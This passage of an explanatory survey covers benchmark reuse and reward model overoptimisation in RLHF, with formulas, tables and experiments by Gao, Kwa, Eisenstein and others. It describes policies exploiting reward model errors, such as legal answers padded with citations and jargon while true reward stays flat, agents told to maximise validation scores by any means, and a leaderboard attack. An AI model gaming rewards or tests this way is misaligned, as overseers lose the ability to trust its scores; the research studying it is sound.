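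The correlation must be calculated from the scores used for the ranking. In one family of related Qwen models, the correlation across all individual questions was 0.90, but the correlation between overall scores was 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. The smaller test accounted for 91% of the sampling variance, and the models agreed less on it. By the formula for correlated errors, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be overstated by about 0.6 standard errors with a correlation of 0.90 and by about 1.5 with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation also depends on what is treated as the random sample. When Yang and Chen used the subjects in the larger test instead of individual questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

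Among the 394 pairs of neighbouring models examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant in 391, even assuming no hidden variants. Ordinary sampling noise is therefore enough to make the order of most neighbouring models uncertain. One of the three significant leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three or more variants. The method assumes a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover a developer who creates new ones in response to benchmark scores.

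### Why reuse has often done less harm than theory allows

Researchers have reused some machine learning benchmarks for years, long enough for the worst-case results to allow severe overfitting. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle competitions in which scores on a reused test set were much too high. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises a later study of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. When other researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks, absolute accuracy changed, but improvements from one model to the next largely carried over.

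One possible explanation is that a successful method retains little information about the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that developed machine learning models on eight datasets. One agent searched for a good model by repeatedly checking validation scores. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but not the validation data or the first agent's code. It largely matched the first agent's performance. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents overfitted, and the spurious gains disappeared once the methods were compressed into short descriptions.

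A short description limits overfitting because a union bound can cover every possible description. But the guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token description. The bound also doesn't apply directly to the first agent's model, only to the second's.

Bertran and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by telling the searching agent only whether each model beat the best so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories, and the error bound is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. The validation sets in this study had at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's loops used 16 to 256 questions. This probably explains part of the difference in overfitting between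 the two studies.

The one-bit feedback is a variant of the Ladder, a leaderboard mechanism that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. The Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Developers who respond mainly to clear improvements behave similarly even without such a rule, which is another explanation for the limited overfitting.

Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark measures several criteria. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Each is the best for some weighting of the tasks, so each can count as an improvement and reveal something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed for k submissions grows with log k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size can grow with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive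 questions.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the weakness on four language model benchmarks with an attack similar to the example of the 10,000 attributes. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed each submission's results by task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, the attacker's final entry took a false first place in 95% of trials, ranking first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack required 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

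## Training a language model against a learned reward

The loops in the previous section scored a model's answers against known correct ones. A request to summarise a report has no single correct answer, and having people grade every attempt during training would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and train the language model to score highly on it. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

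### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a function r̂ that gives every answer a score, on the assumption that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer an answer with a lead of 1 point 73% of the time and one with a lead of 2 points 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model π to maximise

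average r̂ − τ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero if the two models are identical, and 0.69 if π gives only the better half of π₀'s answers, each twice as often as before.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler method that leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the returned answers' distribution from the starting model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

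With either method, the policy is whatever produces the final answers. Its estimated value is the average score the reward model gives those answers, its true value is their average quality as judged by people, and the estimation error is the difference. The comparisons used to train the reward model determine its errors, and the reward model determines the policy, so the policy and the errors depend on the same data.

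### Best-of-n selection with normal errors

Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the score is quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation e. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula as for shrinkage, in which an answer's expected quality is s²/(s² + e²) times its score. This also holds for the highest-scoring answer, however many answers it was chosen from. The next table uses s = e = 1, so the fraction is one half.

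| Answers drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The last column shows the most that any selection rule could achieve, a limit that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives for normally distributed quality. If the standard deviation of the noise doubled, the fraction would fall to one fifth, and the best-scoring of 100 answers would score 5.61 on average but have an average quality of 1.12.

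In this model, the gap between score and quality widens as n grows, but quality never falls. If quality falls in practice, the errors must have a different form from the one the model assumes.

### When a high score is no longer evidence of quality

Suppose half of all answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table gives the probability that an answer is good under three types of independent error: normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often.

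| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

To score 5, a bad answer needs an error one point larger than a good answer does: 5 instead of 4. With normal errors, that extra point reduces the likelihood by a larger factor as scores rise. With Laplace errors, the factor stays the same. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

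*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for independent errors when quality has an upper and a lower limit. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n answer approaches the upper limit if errors are normal and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If errors have heavy tails, quality falls back to that of a randomly drawn answer, even though the score keeps rising.

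Small tests can miss this failure. Suppose the score equals quality except in one answer in 1,000, which gets a huge positive error, and these errors differ so much in size that the largest always decides the winner. This reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one 99.9% of the time. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer rises from 0.50 with one random draw to 0.99 with 10 draws, then falls to 0.95 with 100, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 10,000. Gui and colleagues show that errors limited to the highest-scoring fraction δ of answers have little effect until the number of draws, n, is around 1/δ.

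Normal errors can also cause a decline if their size depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers that score higher on average than wrong ones but vary less. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one when n is roughly

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers lead by 1 point on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about n = 260.

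Strong selection for high scores can fail to raise average quality even when the score's errors average to zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The score has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers, so average quality returns to 0 as selection becomes stronger.

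### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring such a decline with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

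The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

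With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, so the limit was the information in the data.

The experiment measures only the difference between two reward models. If people choose answers that merely look good, a reward model trained on their choices has another error that the experiment cannot detect.

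### Noise in familiar answers and errors on unfamiliar ones

A language model trained against a learned reward can score highly without giving good answers, for two reasons. First, a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons overrates some ordinary answers because of sampling noise, and optimisation favours those answers. Second, optimisation can lead the language model to produce answers unlike any that people compared. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. More comparisons of the original kind would reduce the sampling noise, but they would not correct the reward model's scores for very long answers.

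Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to unfamiliar answers, and they attribute part of the gap that opens before the decline to noise. More comparisons help, which supports the role of noise. The decline is weaker evidence for unfamiliar answers, because heavy tails or uneven errors could also cause it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can have large errors close to the starting model, which optimisation can exploit without moving far.

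Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause quality to decline, they suspect that real errors depend on quality. However, they measured the distribution of scores, not of errors.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that the policy moves to unfamiliar answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. After reinforcement learning against one of them, the reward models' rankings of the new policy's answers agreed less, especially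 when the KL penalty was weak.

In the same study, two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers from the starting model, before it was trained against a reward. They picked different answers more than half the time. Errors on fairly ordinary answers can therefore affect selection too.

Eisenstein and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that used sample splitting. One reward model guided the training, and another, fitted to separate comparisons, scored the result. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from the starting model. The second model cannot reveal errors that both models share, just as a second outcome model could not reveal the shared misspecification in Bastani and colleagues' examples.

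### Results with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M.

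Their theory explains why more data helps so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if these have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, even the best of them is unlikely to be far above average. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The theory assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise to such answers, so the experiments are better evidence for the law than the theory.

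Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers can be checked, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. When Eurus-RM-7B selected the highest-scoring of n answers, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, a random answer was better than the selected one, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. These failures occurred without any training of the language models, though the reward models may have seen few similar programs.

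Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a maximum n for each combination and the other half to test it. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. They could predict where a limit would help about as well from a simple measure of how often the reward model ranked answers correctly as from their measure of the top scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

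*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning experiment in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model's answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The KL penalty limits how strongly the policy can depend on the reward model's errors. Let ε be the error in an answer's score, measured from its average under the starting model. For any t > 0, a standard inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for true quality gives, when applied to the error,

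E_π[ε] ≤ K/t + (1/t) ln E_π₀[exp(tε)].

If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal variable with standard deviation σ, the last term is at most tσ²/2. Choosing the best t then gives

E_π[ε] ≤ σ√(2K).

This bound is Russo and Zou's, with the KL divergence in place of mutual information. If a policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.5, the learned reward can overstate the policy's value by at most σ more than it overstates the starting model's. At a KL divergence of 8, the limit is 4σ. The bound does not guarantee that true quality improves. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

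If the errors are heavy-tailed, exp(tε) has an infinite mean and the bound fails. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), so that one answer in a million has an error above 10,000. These errors average 30,000, so a policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 30, at a KL of 0.006. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million 0.001% of the time gets the same increase at a KL of 0.00008. In both cases, the other answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed score allows an arbitrarily large increase at an arbitrarily small KL.

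Best-of-n cannot concentrate on such rare answers so easily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the probability of a score above x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ), the average score grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). The result does not bound the loss in quality.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that Starling would score too highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A more thorough search might find worse cases.

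In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting K grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL. For best-of-n, that means drawing about ten times as many answers.

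### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces noise only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If k models have errors with variance e² and correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

e²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

*Decision System Engineering* uses this formula to show that 12 judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges. In the earlier example with s = e = 1, half of the winner's score was real. The next table shows how far an ensemble can raise that share.

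| Correlation between errors | Real share with five models | Real share with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best for their biased average.

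A pessimistic ensemble lowers the score when its members disagree, for example by subtracting their standard deviation from the mean. Suppose one of five models gives an off-topic answer a 5 and the others give it 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the pessimistic score is −1. But if all five give a long, unhelpful answer a 3, nothing is subtracted and the score stays at 3. Pessimism prevents overestimation only if the amount subtracted is at least as large as the error.

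*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with a gold model and found that they reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, found more mixed results. Their ensembles of five were more robust than single reward models, and worked better when the members differed in pretraining seeds, not just fine-tuning seeds. Taking the lowest of the five scores generally did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

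None of these ensembles eliminated over-optimisation. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answers. The ensemble members made similar errors in these cases, so neither averaging their rewards nor penalising disagreement could remove these errors.

### Fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers

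Another fix is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. The new labels are independent of the errors that shaped the current policy, and they cover the kinds of answers it now gives. But the next round of optimisation selects on the new reward model's errors, so the policy again depends on them.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of using several rounds. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than after a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It leaves the α term unchanged, so it predicts no reduction in the part of the gap that they attribute to noise.

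Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

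The starting point for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even after the reward model had improved. After four rounds, every version was still slightly over-optimised.
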